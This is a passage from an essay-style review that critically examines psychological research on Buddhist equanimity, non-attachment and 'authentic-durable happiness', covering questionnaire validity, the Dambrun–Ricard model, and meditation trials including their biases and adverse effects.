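Critics could argue that equanimity scales just measure low neuroticism, a personality trait marked by a lasting tendency to worry and get upset. The evidence for this is strong for the even-minded state, which had a correlation of −.74 with neuroticism. Random error in both questionnaires makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction, dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, brings it to about −.87.

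This is not very surprising given the wording. One even-minded item is about being calm "even in moments of stress and tension", and the personality questionnaire that Juneau used has one about staying calm in tense situations.

The overlap matters because neuroticism already predicts happiness. *Dimensions of Mindfulness and Their Relations with Psychological Well-Being and Neuroticism* cites earlier research that puts the correlation at −.46. A scale that correlates at −.74 with neuroticism would therefore correlate at about .34 with happiness (.74 × .46) even if equanimity contributed nothing of its own. A researcher who found a correlation of .34 might take it as support for the Buddha's teaching when it showed only that people who worry less are happier.

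Juneau replies that some of the correlations remain after controlling for neuroticism, age and sex. Even-minded people were still less inclined to react to their thoughts and feelings, and still better at putting bad events into perspective. But even-mindedness was no longer linked to being non-judgemental or to paying attention to what one is doing. So the score seems to measure something besides neuroticism, though much less than the original correlations suggested.

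A Buddhist could also say, rightly, that we should expect the overlap, since anyone who became equanimous would worry less. But the questionnaire can show only that someone is calm, not why, and many people are calm without any training or insight. Buddhaghosa's foolish, untaught person, who stays calm because he hasn't understood what he is looking at, would also get a high score.

This objection does not apply to hedonic independence, which has almost no correlation with neuroticism after controlling for the even-minded score. Hedonic independence might instead reflect low sensitivity to reward, but its correlation with reward sensitivity is −.44, which is far from perfect.

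In PeerJ's *Review History* (2020), a reviewer of Juneau's EQUA-S paper raised a related objection, warning that people would ask why psychologists needed a Buddhist concept when they already had acceptance, non-judgement and "decentering", the ability to see one's thoughts and feelings as passing events. Acceptance correlated fairly weakly with the even-minded state (.33). The objection is stronger against the Equanimity Scale-16, which includes acceptance by design.

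This objection also applies to some extent to the Nonattachment Scale. In Spain, Feliu-Soler and colleagues found that non-attachment correlated at about .74 with decentering. After they accounted for decentering and five aspects of mindfulness, non-attachment explained a further 2.3% of the differences between people in depression, 2.1% in stress, 1.2% in anxiety and 5.7% in resilience. These amounts are small, though unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers did not control for neuroticism, so a critic could say that this extra predictive power only reflects the same calm temperament.

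### Do people know how attached they are?

Nadia would probably have agreed that she was not possessive of the people she loved, until her daughter left medical school. People often discover what they are attached to when they lose it or nearly lose it, and most fill in questionnaires on days when they face no such loss.

Feng and colleagues found signs of this problem in two items. "I am not possessive of the people I love" fitted badly with the rest of the scale, and they suspect that people agree with it because it sounds like the right thing to say. New Zealanders under 45 rated themselves lower than older people who were otherwise equally non-attached on the other item, which is about grieving after a serious loss without becoming overwhelmed. The researchers think this is because fewer of the younger people had been through such a loss, which would mean many of them were guessing.

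High retest reliability doesn't show that a questionnaire is accurate, because someone can be wrong about herself in the same way every month. Comparing people's self-descriptions with another kind of evidence is more useful. For *Awareness Versus Un-Clinging*, Ng, Chow and colleagues surveyed 415 people and studied 71 of them further with interviews and repeated reports from daily life. People who described themselves as less clinging were not significantly more mindful from moment to moment, although they scored higher on a more general measure of mindfulness.

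This is a reason for caution but not a refutation. Being mindful is not the same as not clinging, so the two could be uncorrelated even if everyone described themselves accurately. A study of only 71 people would also usually miss a real correlation of .2.

Some evidence supports people's self-descriptions. Sahdra and colleagues (2015) found that teenagers who reported more non-attachment were more likely to be named by their classmates as kind and helpful. The classmates had not seen the questionnaires, so flattering self-descriptions can't fully explain the result. It shows that the score relates to behavior, although kindness is not the same thing as non-attachment.

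Feliu-Soler and colleagues also gave the scale to 39 people with borderline personality disorder, which often involves an intense fear of abandonment and unstable relationships. People with the disorder should therefore report a lot of clinging. They averaged 3.0 on the six-point scale, against 4.4 for people without the disorder who had never meditated, which is a very large difference. However, the gap was about as large for decentering, so the comparison shows that the scale can detect serious trouble, but not that it detects clinging in particular.

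### Do meditators read the items differently?

Researchers often use these questionnaires to compare meditators with other people, which assumes that both groups understand the items in the same way. Evidence suggests that they sometimes understand questions about mindfulness differently. In the Spanish data, paying close attention to sensations and surroundings had a correlation of .51 with non-attachment among meditators, but only .22 among people who had never meditated. A meditator may notice her heartbeat because she is practising, for example, while someone else may notice it because he is worried about his heart.

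Something similar might have affected the Nonattachment Scale from the beginning. Feng and colleagues mention the possibility that so few negative items were kept because the Buddhist experts and the American public understood them differently. A monk may see getting upset when things go wrong as a clear sign of clinging, while someone else may see it as a normal reaction to a cancelled flight.

Feng and colleagues compared 125 regular meditators with 275 other people to see whether meditators answered any items differently from non-meditators with the same overall level of non-attachment. They found no such items, which suggests that the individual items work the same way in both groups.

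However, this method can't detect a difference that affects every item equally. Suppose a man who has meditated for ten years notices each small twinge of possessiveness and gives himself fours, while his brother has never looked for any and gives himself fives. The brother will seem less attached, and no single item will look odd. A committed Buddhist could also score too high, because he knows which answers a Buddhist ought to give. The instructions tell people to describe their real experience rather than what they think it should be, but a person may sincerely confuse the two. We also couldn't tell from either brother's score how he would react if someone stole his car.

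## Is authentic-durable happiness different from ordinary happiness?

A low score for clinging doesn't show that someone is happy, because a man could shrug off the theft of his car and still find life dreary. To test whether letting go brings a better kind of happiness, psychologists have to measure that happiness separately. The French social psychologist Michaël Dambrun and Matthieu Ricard have tried to measure what they call authentic-durable happiness, meaning lasting contentment and inner peace that depend little on circumstances. The concept closely follows Ricard's account of sukha.

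### Two routes from the self to happiness

In *Self-Centeredness and Selflessness*, Dambrun and Ricard (2011) propose that the kind of happiness people have depends on how they see themselves. They call this the Self-centeredness/Selflessness Happiness Model. The paper is purely theoretical, but it describes two causal chains that researchers can test.

The self-centred chain starts with a person who sees herself as permanent, independent and sharply separate from everything else. She gives her own interests too much importance and works to get pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones. Success brings her pleasure that soon fades, while failure brings "afflictive" emotions such as frustration, anger and jealousy. The result is fluctuating happiness. For example, if Ruth treated promotions as a measure of her worth, she might be elated for a few weeks after getting one, then bitter for months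 when she was passed over for the next.

The selfless chain starts with a flexible sense of self and a feeling of connection with other people and with nature. Someone who sees herself this way tries to live in harmony with her surroundings, and she feels benevolence, compassion and respect. These feelings are supposed to be steadier than pleasure because they don't depend on getting anything in return. For example, a person can love someone who doesn't love her back. Her emotions become more stable and she feels in harmony with herself and the world, which leads to authentic-durable happiness.

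The self-centred chain is close to the Buddha's account of craving, but his twelve links do not include harmony, which is central to the selfless chain.

Benevolence may not make happiness more stable, since compassion can itself bring suffering, as some Buddhist authors accept. It might free people from some worries about themselves but lead them to worry about others instead. Researchers have to test whether benevolent people actually have steadier moods.

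### The two questionnaires

In *Measuring happiness*, Dambrun, Ricard and colleagues (2012) built a questionnaire for each kind of happiness and tested both on 735 people in France. The Subjective Fluctuating Happiness Scale has ten statements, such as "My level of happiness is rather unstable, sometimes high, sometimes low." People rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

On the Subjective Authentic–Durable Happiness Scale (SA-DHS), people rate their "regular level" of thirteen things from very low to very high. Eight measure contentment: overall well-being, happiness, pleasure, bliss, satisfaction, beatitude, fulfilment and joy. Five measure inner peace: peace of mind, serenity, inner peace, inner calm and plenitude. The researchers added three negative words, such as "displeasure", to catch people who give the same answer to everything, but these don't count towards the score.

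Both questionnaires are reliable. Alpha was .89 for the fluctuating happiness scale and .93 for the durable happiness scale (SA-DHS). About 170 people answered twice, three months apart, and their scores correlated at .85 for fluctuating and .90 for durable happiness.

A factor analysis of all the items produced three groups: fluctuating happiness, contentment and inner peace. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at −.48, so they share about 23% of their variation. Contentment and inner peace correlated at .74, so they share about 55%.

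The researchers also asked about people's values. Those who prized achievement and power had slightly more fluctuating happiness (r = .19), and those who prized benevolence and concern for everyone had slightly more durable happiness (r = .23). Neither set of values had a clear relation to the other kind of happiness. The model predicts this pattern, but correlations this small account for only about 5% of the differences in happiness between people.

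People who scored high on "fluctuating happiness" reported more negative emotion, more depression and less satisfaction with life than other people, but not noticeably more positive emotion. The name is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests great pleasure followed by unhappiness. The scale's wording probably contributes to these results, since one statement mentions "great disappointments" and another describes periods of pleasure that displeasure always follows. Dambrun and colleagues accept that they still need to check whether the scale differs from a questionnaire for bipolar disorder.

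### Evidence for the two chains

In a later paper with the same main title, *Self-centeredness and selflessness*, Dambrun (2017) tested the model on 243 French adults and then on another 304. He measured self-centredness by averaging scores for egocentrism ("me first, then the others") and materialism. He measured selflessness by combining a questionnaire on self-transcendence with one on connection to other people, in which people choose between pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees.

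In both surveys, self-centred people reported more fluctuating happiness (.36 and .22) and selfless people reported more durable happiness (.36 and .48). Selflessness had almost no relation to fluctuating happiness (−.07 and −.02). Dambrun counts this in favour of the model because it suggests two separate paths. But it fits poorly with the claim that selflessness makes happiness stable. If it did, selfless people should report fewer ups and downs than others. They reported about as many, but a higher regular level of happiness.

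The second survey also examined what connects self-centredness and selflessness to happiness. Dambrun concludes that afflictive emotions fully explain the link between self-centredness and fluctuating happiness, but by his own figures they account for a little under a third of it. Emotional stability, or low neuroticism, accounts for about as much, though that estimate is not statistically significant. Feelings of harmony and emotional stability together account for about 60% of the link between selflessness and durable happiness.

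Some of that 60% may come from asking similar questions twice. One self-transcendence item is "My peace of mind is not so easily upset as it used to be", and "peace of mind" is also on the SA-DHS. One harmony item, about harmony between a person's ideals and her current life, closely resembles "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" from the standard life satisfaction questionnaire. The survey was also cross-sectional, so it can't show what causes what. When Dambrun tested the second chain in reverse, from durable happiness through harmony to selflessness, the result was also significant. The model allows for influence in both directions, so this result doesn't refute it.

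Another result from this survey is harder to reconcile with Ricard's account, in which a happy person has largely overcome afflictive emotions. People's ratings of their regular levels of fifteen such emotions, including hostility, jealousy and fear, had practically no correlation with durable happiness (−.05). The answer format may have hidden a real relation, because some people choose high numbers whatever the question. In the 2012 data, durable happiness was associated with less negative emotion (about −.3), though most of that relation disappeared once the researchers took fluctuating happiness into account.

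Nicolas Pellerin, Eric Raufaste and Dambrun tried to avoid the problems of asking people to sum up their lives. Pellerin's doctoral thesis, *Bien-être et résilience en temps de crise* (2021), describes how they sent 63 people text messages five times a day for two days and collected 482 reports. Three questions measured selflessness by asking how connected people felt to others, how strongly they noticed the boundaries of their bodies, and how far they felt at one with everything. Two more were about harmony with themselves and with others, and two were about happiness and inner peace.

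Reports of more selflessness came with more happiness, and feelings of harmony accounted for 86% of the link. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone prompted by a text message during lunch may not see much difference between being in harmony with herself and being at peace. In a news report on the study, *Selflessness and feeling in harmony with others coincides with greater happiness* (Ellwood, 2021), Pellerin explains that the analysis could not separate selfless people from selfless moments. The analysis also did not test whether selflessness made happiness more stable.

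He tested this in a follow-up with 74 people during France's first coronavirus lockdown, who answered seven times a day for five days. More selfless people were happier, and their happiness changed less from day to day. When people became more selfless than usual, their happiness was also steadier at the next report and on the following day.

This is the best evidence for the model so far, because the researchers observed stability over time rather than relying on people's general impressions of it. It also suggests that the fluctuating scale may have missed a real effect in Dambrun's surveys. But five days is a short time, and people in lockdown had fewer of the successes and disappointments that would test their happiness. The follow-up supports the idea that selfless people are steadier, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of people who score high on the SA-DHS.

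### Is it distinct from pleasure and life satisfaction?

Ricard says there is no direct relationship between pleasure and happiness, yet "pleasure" is one of the thirteen items on the SA-DHS, along with "joy" and "bliss". In the factor analysis of both questionnaires together, "pleasure" loaded .83 on contentment, tied with "happiness" for the highest loading of all. French people who reported a high regular level of happiness generally reported a high regular level of pleasure as well.

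A hedonist could therefore score very well on this questionnaire. A retired man with good health, plenty of money and a table at his favourite restaurant every night could honestly give himself sixes and sevens for contentment, and probably for peace of mind too. None of the SA-DHS items are about bad times, so his score wouldn't show whether his happiness would last if he lost his money, even though independence from circumstances is part of the definition of authentic-durable happiness.

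The SA-DHS also overlaps heavily with existing measures. In France, its correlation with life satisfaction was between .60 and .67. Its correlation with subjective well-being, a standard measure that combines life satisfaction, frequent positive emotion and infrequent negative emotion, was as high as .71. That is almost as high as the correlation between the questionnaire's own two halves, contentment and inner peace (.74), which are treated as parts of one thing. It is therefore hard to argue from these correlations that durable happiness is distinct from subjective well-being.

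Defenders of the scale can point to inner peace, which older happiness questionnaires mostly leave out. Dambrun and colleagues found that among equally content people, those with more inner peace were less depressed and distressed. Contentment made no difference to depression or distress once inner peace was taken into account. They also measured the stress hormone cortisol in the saliva of 78 psychology students. Students with higher SA-DHS scores had slightly less cortisol (−.22), mainly because of inner peace, while life satisfaction had no significant relation to it. With so few students, though, −.22 is only just significant, and cortisol varies so much during the day that the researchers recommended repeating the test with several samples from each person.

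Inner peace looks less distinct from contentment in Italian data. In *Measuring and Assessing Fluctuating and Authentic–Durable Happiness in Italian Samples*, Monacis, Limone and colleagues (2021) gave both questionnaires to 544 people and then to another 1,274. The three separate factors found in France did not fit the first group's answers well. A better-fitting model treated contentment as general happiness, which affects the answers to every item, and estimated what inner peace and fluctuation added. Only about 5.5% of the variation in inner-peace scores was specific to inner peace, and the scores mostly measured contentment. Monacis and colleagues, who include Dambrun, still regard inner peace as a separate dimension.

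The evidence for separating durable from fluctuating happiness is stronger. About 31% of the variation in the Italians' fluctuating scores was specific to fluctuation. But people rate single words on one questionnaire and agree or disagree with sentences on the other. Dambrun and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could artificially lower the correlation between the questionnaires and help to produce separate factors.

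A simpler possibility is that both scores describe a single kind of happiness. The SA-DHS measures how high a person's happiness usually is, and the fluctuating scale measures how much it varies, just as a city's temperature has both an average and a range.

### Is it durable?

People complete the SA-DHS once, in a few minutes, and the only sign of durability in its questions is the word "regular". Dambrun and colleagues report that replacing it with "permanent" doesn't change the scale's statistical properties. People probably don't take the words literally, since hardly anyone has a permanent level of joy. *Secure attachment may foster psychological momentum through building enduring happiness*, a recent study of people who exercise regularly, reworded the questions to cover the past four weeks, so someone could score high on durable happiness because of a good month at work.

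A person with violent mood swings could give the same accurate summary of them every time, so the retest correlation of .90 doesn't answer this objection. The Italian retest correlations were also lower, at .71 for durable happiness and .63 for fluctuating happiness among 138 people over twelve weeks. The researchers collected their data between December 2019 and July 2020, so the pandemic may have disrupted some of these people's lives. But happiness that depends little on circumstances should hold up fairly well through such disruption.

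A better test would follow people's moods over time. Suppose three people rate their happiness out of 10 every evening for a week:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mean | Variance | Average squared daily change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Leo | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8.6 | 34.5 |
| Priya | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.6 | 4.5 |

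Variance is the average squared distance from a person's own mean. All three people could truthfully say their happiness that week was about 6, but only Maya's was steady. Leo and Priya have the same variance because they have the same seven scores in a different order. Leo swings up and down almost every day, while Priya may just have been getting over the flu. To distinguish such patterns, researchers also look at the change from one report to the next, as Pellerin did in his follow-up.

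A small variance wouldn't prove that Maya's happiness is durable. She may have had a quiet week, and someone who rated every day a 2 would have an even smaller variance. Researchers would need to follow people for months and record what happened to them as well as how they felt. If Maya and Leo both lost their jobs, and Maya fell from 6 to 5 for two days while Leo fell to 2 for a month, that would be evidence that her happiness depended less on circumstances. The SA-DHS would be useful if people's initial scores predicted how far their happiness fell and how quickly it recovered, even among people with the same average mood, life satisfaction and neuroticism.

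Ricard might object that mood is the wrong thing to track. He counts the Dalai Lama as happy even while he grieved for the Tibetan protesters, when his evening mood rating would presumably have dropped. Researchers could address this by asking about sadness and inner peace separately in every report. If Ricard is right, some people's inner peace should stay almost level on days when their sadness rises sharply. If it always falls as sadness rises, "inner peace" is probably just another name for a good mood.

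## Does meditation make people less attached and happier?

If Maya had meditated every morning for ten years, the meditation might explain her steady week. But she might have been just as steady before she started, and steady people may find it easier to keep up a daily practice. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart just by comparing people who meditate with people who don't.

### Comparing meditators with other people

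In *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators*, Saketh, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) studied 103 healthy adults in Bengaluru, India. They focused mainly on non-duality, an experience in which the boundary between oneself and the world seems to dissolve, but also measured non-attachment with the seven-item Nonattachment Scale. The 42 advanced meditators had practised Isha Yoga for about 5,500 hours on average and had completed an eight-day retreat. The 33 novices had practised for about 1,600 hours, and the 28 controls had never meditated.

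The advanced meditators scored highest on non-attachment. People with more lifetime hours of practice also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation (based on people's order, not their exact figures) of .44. So did people who reported more non-duality while watching their breath (.51).

Both groups of meditators scored significantly higher than the controls. But the advanced meditators did not differ significantly from the novices, although they had practised for more than three times as long. The correlation with hours of practice seems to include the controls, who all had zero, so much of it could come from the gap between meditators and controls rather than a steady rise in scores with practice.

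That gap has several possible causes. The researchers recruited the meditators at yoga centres and the controls among local students. They matched the controls for age, education and social background, but they couldn't match them for wanting to meditate. Someone who joins a yoga centre may already care less about money and status than other people do, or may learn there that she should care less about them.

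Self-selection continues after people start meditating. Suppose 100 people take up meditation. Fifty are easy-going and score 5 on a non-attachment questionnaire, and fifty are worriers who score 3. Ten years later, 40 of the easy-going people and 10 of the worriers are still meditating. The average score among the meditators has risen from 4 to 4.6, although nobody's own score has changed.

Bowles, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Dose-Response Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Interventions on Well-Being*, warn that this sort of bias may explain why long-term practice and retreats seem beneficial. They cite estimates that, of the people who quit meditation apps within four weeks, about 90% quit in the first seven days.

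Meditators may also live differently from other people. A Brazilian study, *Role of meditation on the essence of self in the psychological profile* (Arantes, Perrotti and colleagues, 2025), compared 29 people who didn't meditate with 23 experts in a practice that combines visualisation, a mantra and breath control. The experts, who had meditated for 15 years on average, reported less stress, more resilience and a better quality of life. But 96% of them exercised, compared with 62% of the controls, and their tradition recommends a vegetarian diet and avoiding alcohol. A senior instructor chose the experts by judging how well they meditated, so people who had got little out of meditation were unlikely to take part. The researchers accept that they can't conclude meditation had any effect.

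The researchers also had trouble with an empathy questionnaire that includes a statement about going "to pieces" when somebody badly needs help in an emergency. They thought the questionnaire counted this reaction as empathy, so a compassionate person could score lower for staying calm. The meditators' tradition regards the same reaction as a failure to help.

### A month in a monastery

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the same people before and after a period of intensive practice. *Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators* (Montero-Marin, Puebla-Guedea and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of this kind at a monastery in northern Spain. The 19 participants spent eight or nine hours a day practising Vipassana, a Buddhist meditation that aims at insight into how experience works. They kept silent, ate vegetarian food and had no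 contact with the outside world. The control group was 19 experienced meditators of similar age, sex and education who stayed at home and kept to their usual sessions of 40 to 50 minutes.

Non-attachment rose by 11.2% in the retreat group at the monastery, from 122.6 to 136.3 on the full 30-item scale, which runs from 30 to 180. The control group at home gained nearly three-fifths as much, rising by 6.6% from 120.5 to 128.4. The difference between the gains was statistically significant, but it was only about 0.2 of a point per item on a six-point scale.

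It isn't clear why the controls improved. They had all taken a mindfulness course with the research group, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. People also sometimes answer a questionnaire differently the second time.

The results for happiness were mixed. Positive emotion rose by 9% in the retreat group and fell slightly in the control group. Changes in negative emotion and life satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

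Montero-Marin and colleagues then tested whether people whose non-attachment rose more also improved more in other ways. These people had larger improvements in life satisfaction, negative emotion and the balance of positive over negative emotion. But the rise in non-attachment was not significantly related to the change in positive emotion, which was the retreat's clearest gain in happiness. The researchers suggest that non-attachment may be the "keystone" of the changes that meditation brings, but these results don't support so strong a claim. The changes all took place over the same month, so people may have become less attached because they felt better. The researchers also ran 44 tests of this kind, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance. Ten were, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain any one of them.

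Surprisingly, self-directedness, a personality trait that includes purposefulness and discipline, fell by 19% in the retreat group and by 3% in the control group. It tended to fall most in the people whose non-attachment rose most. The researchers point out that people need discipline to sign up for such a retreat but may need less of it by the end, after weeks without their usual responsibilities. They did not test anyone later, so nobody knows whether the participants' sense of purpose recovered when they went home.

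Because the researchers did not assign people to the retreat at random, the two groups may have differed from the start. The retreat also changed nearly everything about people's lives for a month. Montero-Marin and colleagues mention silence, diet, being in a group, the teacher and people's expectations as possible causes of the improvement. A month without email might make many people happier even if they never meditated. People who gave up a month for the retreat also had a reason to believe it was worth it.

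The Shamatha Project, which the neuroscientist Clifford Saron led at a retreat centre in Colorado, dealt better with self-selection. In 2007 his team recruited 60 experienced meditators who all wanted to attend a three-month retreat, then randomly assigned half to attend and half to wait for a later one. The teacher was B. Alan Wallace, who had helped Ekman and Ricard define sukha as a state of flourishing.

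In 2011 Baljinder Sahdra, who led the development of the Nonattachment Scale, and her colleagues reported the effects on a combined score of anxiety, depression, well-being and several personality traits. The first group improved while the waiting group did not. The waiting group then improved during its own retreat, and the gains were still there about five months later.

Temperament can't easily explain this benefit, because people were randomly assigned to go first or wait. But those on the waiting list were living their ordinary lives, so the benefit could have come from rest, company or Wallace's encouragement as well as from meditation. The combined score also did not include non-attachment.

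### Eighteen months of meditation or English

A trial can separate the effects of meditation from those of company and encouragement by giving the control group a different activity that provides as much of both. The Age-Well trial in Caen, France, randomly assigned 137 healthy retired people aged 65 to 84 to meditation training, English classes or no training. Schlosser, Klimecki and colleagues (2023) call it the longest randomised meditation training so far in *An 18-month meditation training selectively improves psychological well-being in older adults*.

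The meditators learned mindfulness for nine months, then loving-kindness and compassion for another nine. They met for two hours a week, practised at home for at least 20 minutes a day and had one five-hour day of intensive practice. The language students followed the same timetable. *Effects of Meditation Training and Non-Native Language Training on Cognition* reports that the two courses also had the same number of teachers per class, with similar expertise.

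Schlosser and colleagues measured well-being in three ways. They used the World Health Organization's questionnaire on psychological quality of life and a standard questionnaire on self-acceptance, relationships, independence, coping with daily life, purpose and personal growth. They also combined existing questionnaires on awareness, connection with others and insight into one's own mind, qualities that meditation is supposed to train.

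The table shows the meditators' change over 18 months minus the change in each comparison group. These differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Advantage over English classes | Advantage over no training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard well-being questionnaire | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
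| Psychological quality of life | 0.36 (not significant after correction) | 0.34 (not significant after correction) |
| Awareness | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Connection | 0.30 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Insight | 0.31 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Composite of awareness, connection and insight | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On the standard questionnaire, meditation did no better than learning English or doing nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with English was −0.37 to 0.18, so the trial fairly clearly rules out a medium-sized benefit on this questionnaire.

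The meditators' average quality-of-life score rose from 22.8 to 23.6, which looks more promising. But the other two groups started at about 24, and the meditators finished level with the language students and just below the people who had received no training. Groups that start unusually low tend to move back towards the average whatever they do, and Schlosser and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened here.

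The composite shows a real difference, but it largely measures what the meditation course taught, such as noticing bodily sensations and controlling one's attention. The language students would presumably have a similar advantage on an English vocabulary test. The meditators also came out ahead partly because the other groups declined. For example, the meditators' scores for connection hardly changed (0.04), while the language students' fell by 0.26.

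Schlosser and colleagues suggest that standard questionnaires may miss the kinds of well-being that long practice develops, such as the jhānas. That is possible, though few 70-year-old beginners would reach a jhāna by meditating for 20 minutes a day. If meditation brings the deep sense of well-being that Ricard describes, it should also affect people's answers about self-acceptance and purpose somewhat.

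The trial did not measure non-attachment. Its closest measure was non-reactivity, which is half of what the Equanimity Scale-16 covers. The meditators' average non-reactivity score rose from 9.2 to 10.5, while the other two groups' averages fell slightly. But the meditators' score for seeing thoughts and feelings from a distance barely changed (34.4 to 34.6). Both scores were parts of the composite, and the researchers did not report separate tests of them, so these results are only suggestive.

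### Practices that question the self

Age-Well taught mindfulness and kindness, but Buddhists would expect more from practices in which meditators directly examine craving and the self. *Effectiveness of Deconstructive Meditative Practices in Improving Mental Health and Well-being* (Lamas-Morales, García-Rubio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of such practices, with 2,457 participants. In "deconstructive" practices, meditators look closely at their experience until they see that it keeps changing and that the mind constructs the self. The researchers also searched for studies of Tibetan, Zen, Hindu and Sufi practices, but every study that qualified was about Vipassana or a variant of it. The courses lasted 5 to 30 days.

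Sixteen of the 18 studies found a significant improvement in at least one measure of mental health or well-being. This standard is easy to meet, because a study that tests ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result even if the training does nothing (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Only four of the studies were randomised. Lamas-Morales and colleagues mostly rated these as raising "some concerns" or having a "high risk" of bias, mainly because participants rated themselves and knew which treatment they had received. They rated most of the other 14 as having a "moderate" or "serious" risk, often because the groups differed in other ways or data were missing. In a study from Oman, for instance, the meditators were 40 years old on average, while the controls were university students with an average age of 20. A study of 195 people on retreats in the United States recorded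 101 dropouts.

The researchers sensibly decided not to pool the results because the designs, participants and measures differed too much. An average across prisoners, psychiatric nurses and people with migraine would not describe any of them well, and it would have made biased results look more precise than they were.

The four randomised trials had mixed results. Two tested a five-day course, with about two hours of practice a day, for people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and found no benefit for depression. A small trial with 26 nurses found gains in emotional intelligence. In the fourth, Thai students took a month-long programme on impermanence, suffering and not-self. They became less anxious and depressed than students who received no training, and scored higher on a test of insight into Buddhist principles.

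Across the 18 studies, the benefits tended to be smaller when the control group received another treatment than when it received nothing, so some of the benefit may come from attention, company or hope. Longer retreats tended to have larger effects, but people on them also get more rest and more of the teacher's time.

Only one of the 18 studies, the one on the Spanish retreat, measured non-attachment. Lamas-Morales and colleagues list self-directedness among the traits that improved, but Montero-Marin's participants became less self-directed.

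Another review, *Enhancing Traumatic Stress Recovery Through Nonattachment Principles*, covers treatments for trauma. Six of its seven randomised trials found significant improvements over a control group, with medium to large effects on post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression. Where researchers measured non-attachment, it rose by about 9%, which is hard to interpret on its own because the Spanish controls improved by 6.6% without a retreat. Some of the treatments also taught self-compassion or yoga, so the trials are better evidence for the programmes as a whole than for non-attachment itself.

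### When meditation goes badly

Only two of the 18 studies of deconstructive practices mentioned harm. One reported muscle pain from sitting for long periods. In the other, a person with migraine left a retreat after having hallucinations, which the researchers thought medication might have caused. In the other 16 studies, there may have been no harm to report, or participants may not have been asked about it.

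Researchers find many more problems when they ask meditators about them. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, a plan for a long-term study, cites estimates that 31% to 58% of meditators have had intense and unpleasant experiences, depending on the questionnaire. About 9% have had experiences that made it harder to function. These include strong emotions, reliving a trauma and altered perception, and people with more practice report them more often.

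In 2021 the psychologist Willoughby Britton and her colleagues published interviews with 96 people who had taken eight-week mindfulness courses. They found that 58% had unpleasant effects and 37% had effects that interfered with daily life. Between 6% and 14% had lasting bad effects, which were associated with being constantly on edge or with dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings).

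These figures don't show how often meditation causes these problems, because people also have panic attacks and bad memories when they aren't meditating. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* notes that some researchers think studies miss a great deal of harm, while others think people are mostly reporting stress they would have had anyway.

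A randomised trial with large samples from the United States and Britain supports the second view for short sessions. In *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, people who did a brief meditation were no more likely to report a distressing experience than people who used the internet as usual. But ten-minute sessions were more likely to cause distress than five-minute ones. The results are reassuring about apps, but they don't show what happens to people who meditate for nine hours a day.

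Some of the possible harms of meditation closely resemble the non-attachment it aims for. In 2017 Jared Lindahl, Britton and colleagues published interviews with 60 Western Buddhists who had experienced difficulties in meditation. Some described losing their emotions, or losing interest in things they used to care about. Meditators and their teachers disagreed about whether particular changes were signs of progress or illness. The researchers had sought out people with difficulties, so they couldn't estimate how common such experiences are.

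Emotional flattening is a serious problem for research on equanimity because someone who no longer enjoys anything could score higher than before on Juneau's measure of hedonic independence. Researchers who relied on that measure could mistake harm for improvement. They should also ask people how much they enjoy things and whether they still have projects they care about. The fall in self-directedness at the Spanish monastery may have been a harmless effect of having nothing to organise, but researchers should follow up changes like this.

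### How much of the credit belongs to non-attachment?

Non-attachment can explain the benefits of meditation only if meditating makes people less attached and becoming less attached makes them happier. No randomised trial described here tests both steps in the same people with a control group that gets equal company and attention.

The Spanish retreat gives a rough idea of how much non-attachment might contribute. Non-attachment accounted for about 14% of the differences between people in how much their emotional balance changed, and about 39% of the differences in how much their life satisfaction changed. Even if these links were entirely causal, other factors would explain most of the differences in both. The life satisfaction figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the retreat did not raise life satisfaction significantly more than staying at home did.

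Age-Well is better evidence about the effects of company and attention, because its control group had as much of both as the meditators. Compared with that group, the benefit of meditation for general well-being was close to zero on one questionnaire and uncertain on the other. This suggests that much of the gain people report after retreats comes from the other things that happen there, although a retreat also involves far more meditation than a weekly class.

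Expectation is harder to rule out, because people know whether they are meditating or learning English. Schlosser and colleagues asked participants how much they expected their course to improve their well-being, and those who expected more did not consistently gain more. But neither did those who practised more, or those who seemed to themselves and their teachers to be benefiting. With only 45 people in the meditation group, the trial could easily have missed any of these relationships.

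Bowles and colleagues have designed a trial that deals with some of these problems. They plan to randomly assign at least 688 people to meditate for 4, 10, 20 or 30 minutes a day for four weeks, and to measure their well-being, non-attachment and equanimity. Because everyone meditates, expectations should differ less between groups than in a trial that compares meditation with no treatment. If people who meditated for longer became less attached, and their well-being rose afterwards, that would be good evidence that meditation reduces attachment and that reduced attachment improves well-being.

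Recruitment went slowly. The researchers paused it after about six weeks because many applicants were fraudulent, and they had enrolled only 70 people by the end of 2024. They hoped to publish in March 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The trial excludes people with a serious mental illness or a recent bereavement, who might be helped or harmed most by letting go. Even the most diligent participant will have meditated for only 14 hours in total, less than two days' practice at the Spanish monastery.

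## Do experienced meditators react differently to pain, reward and death?

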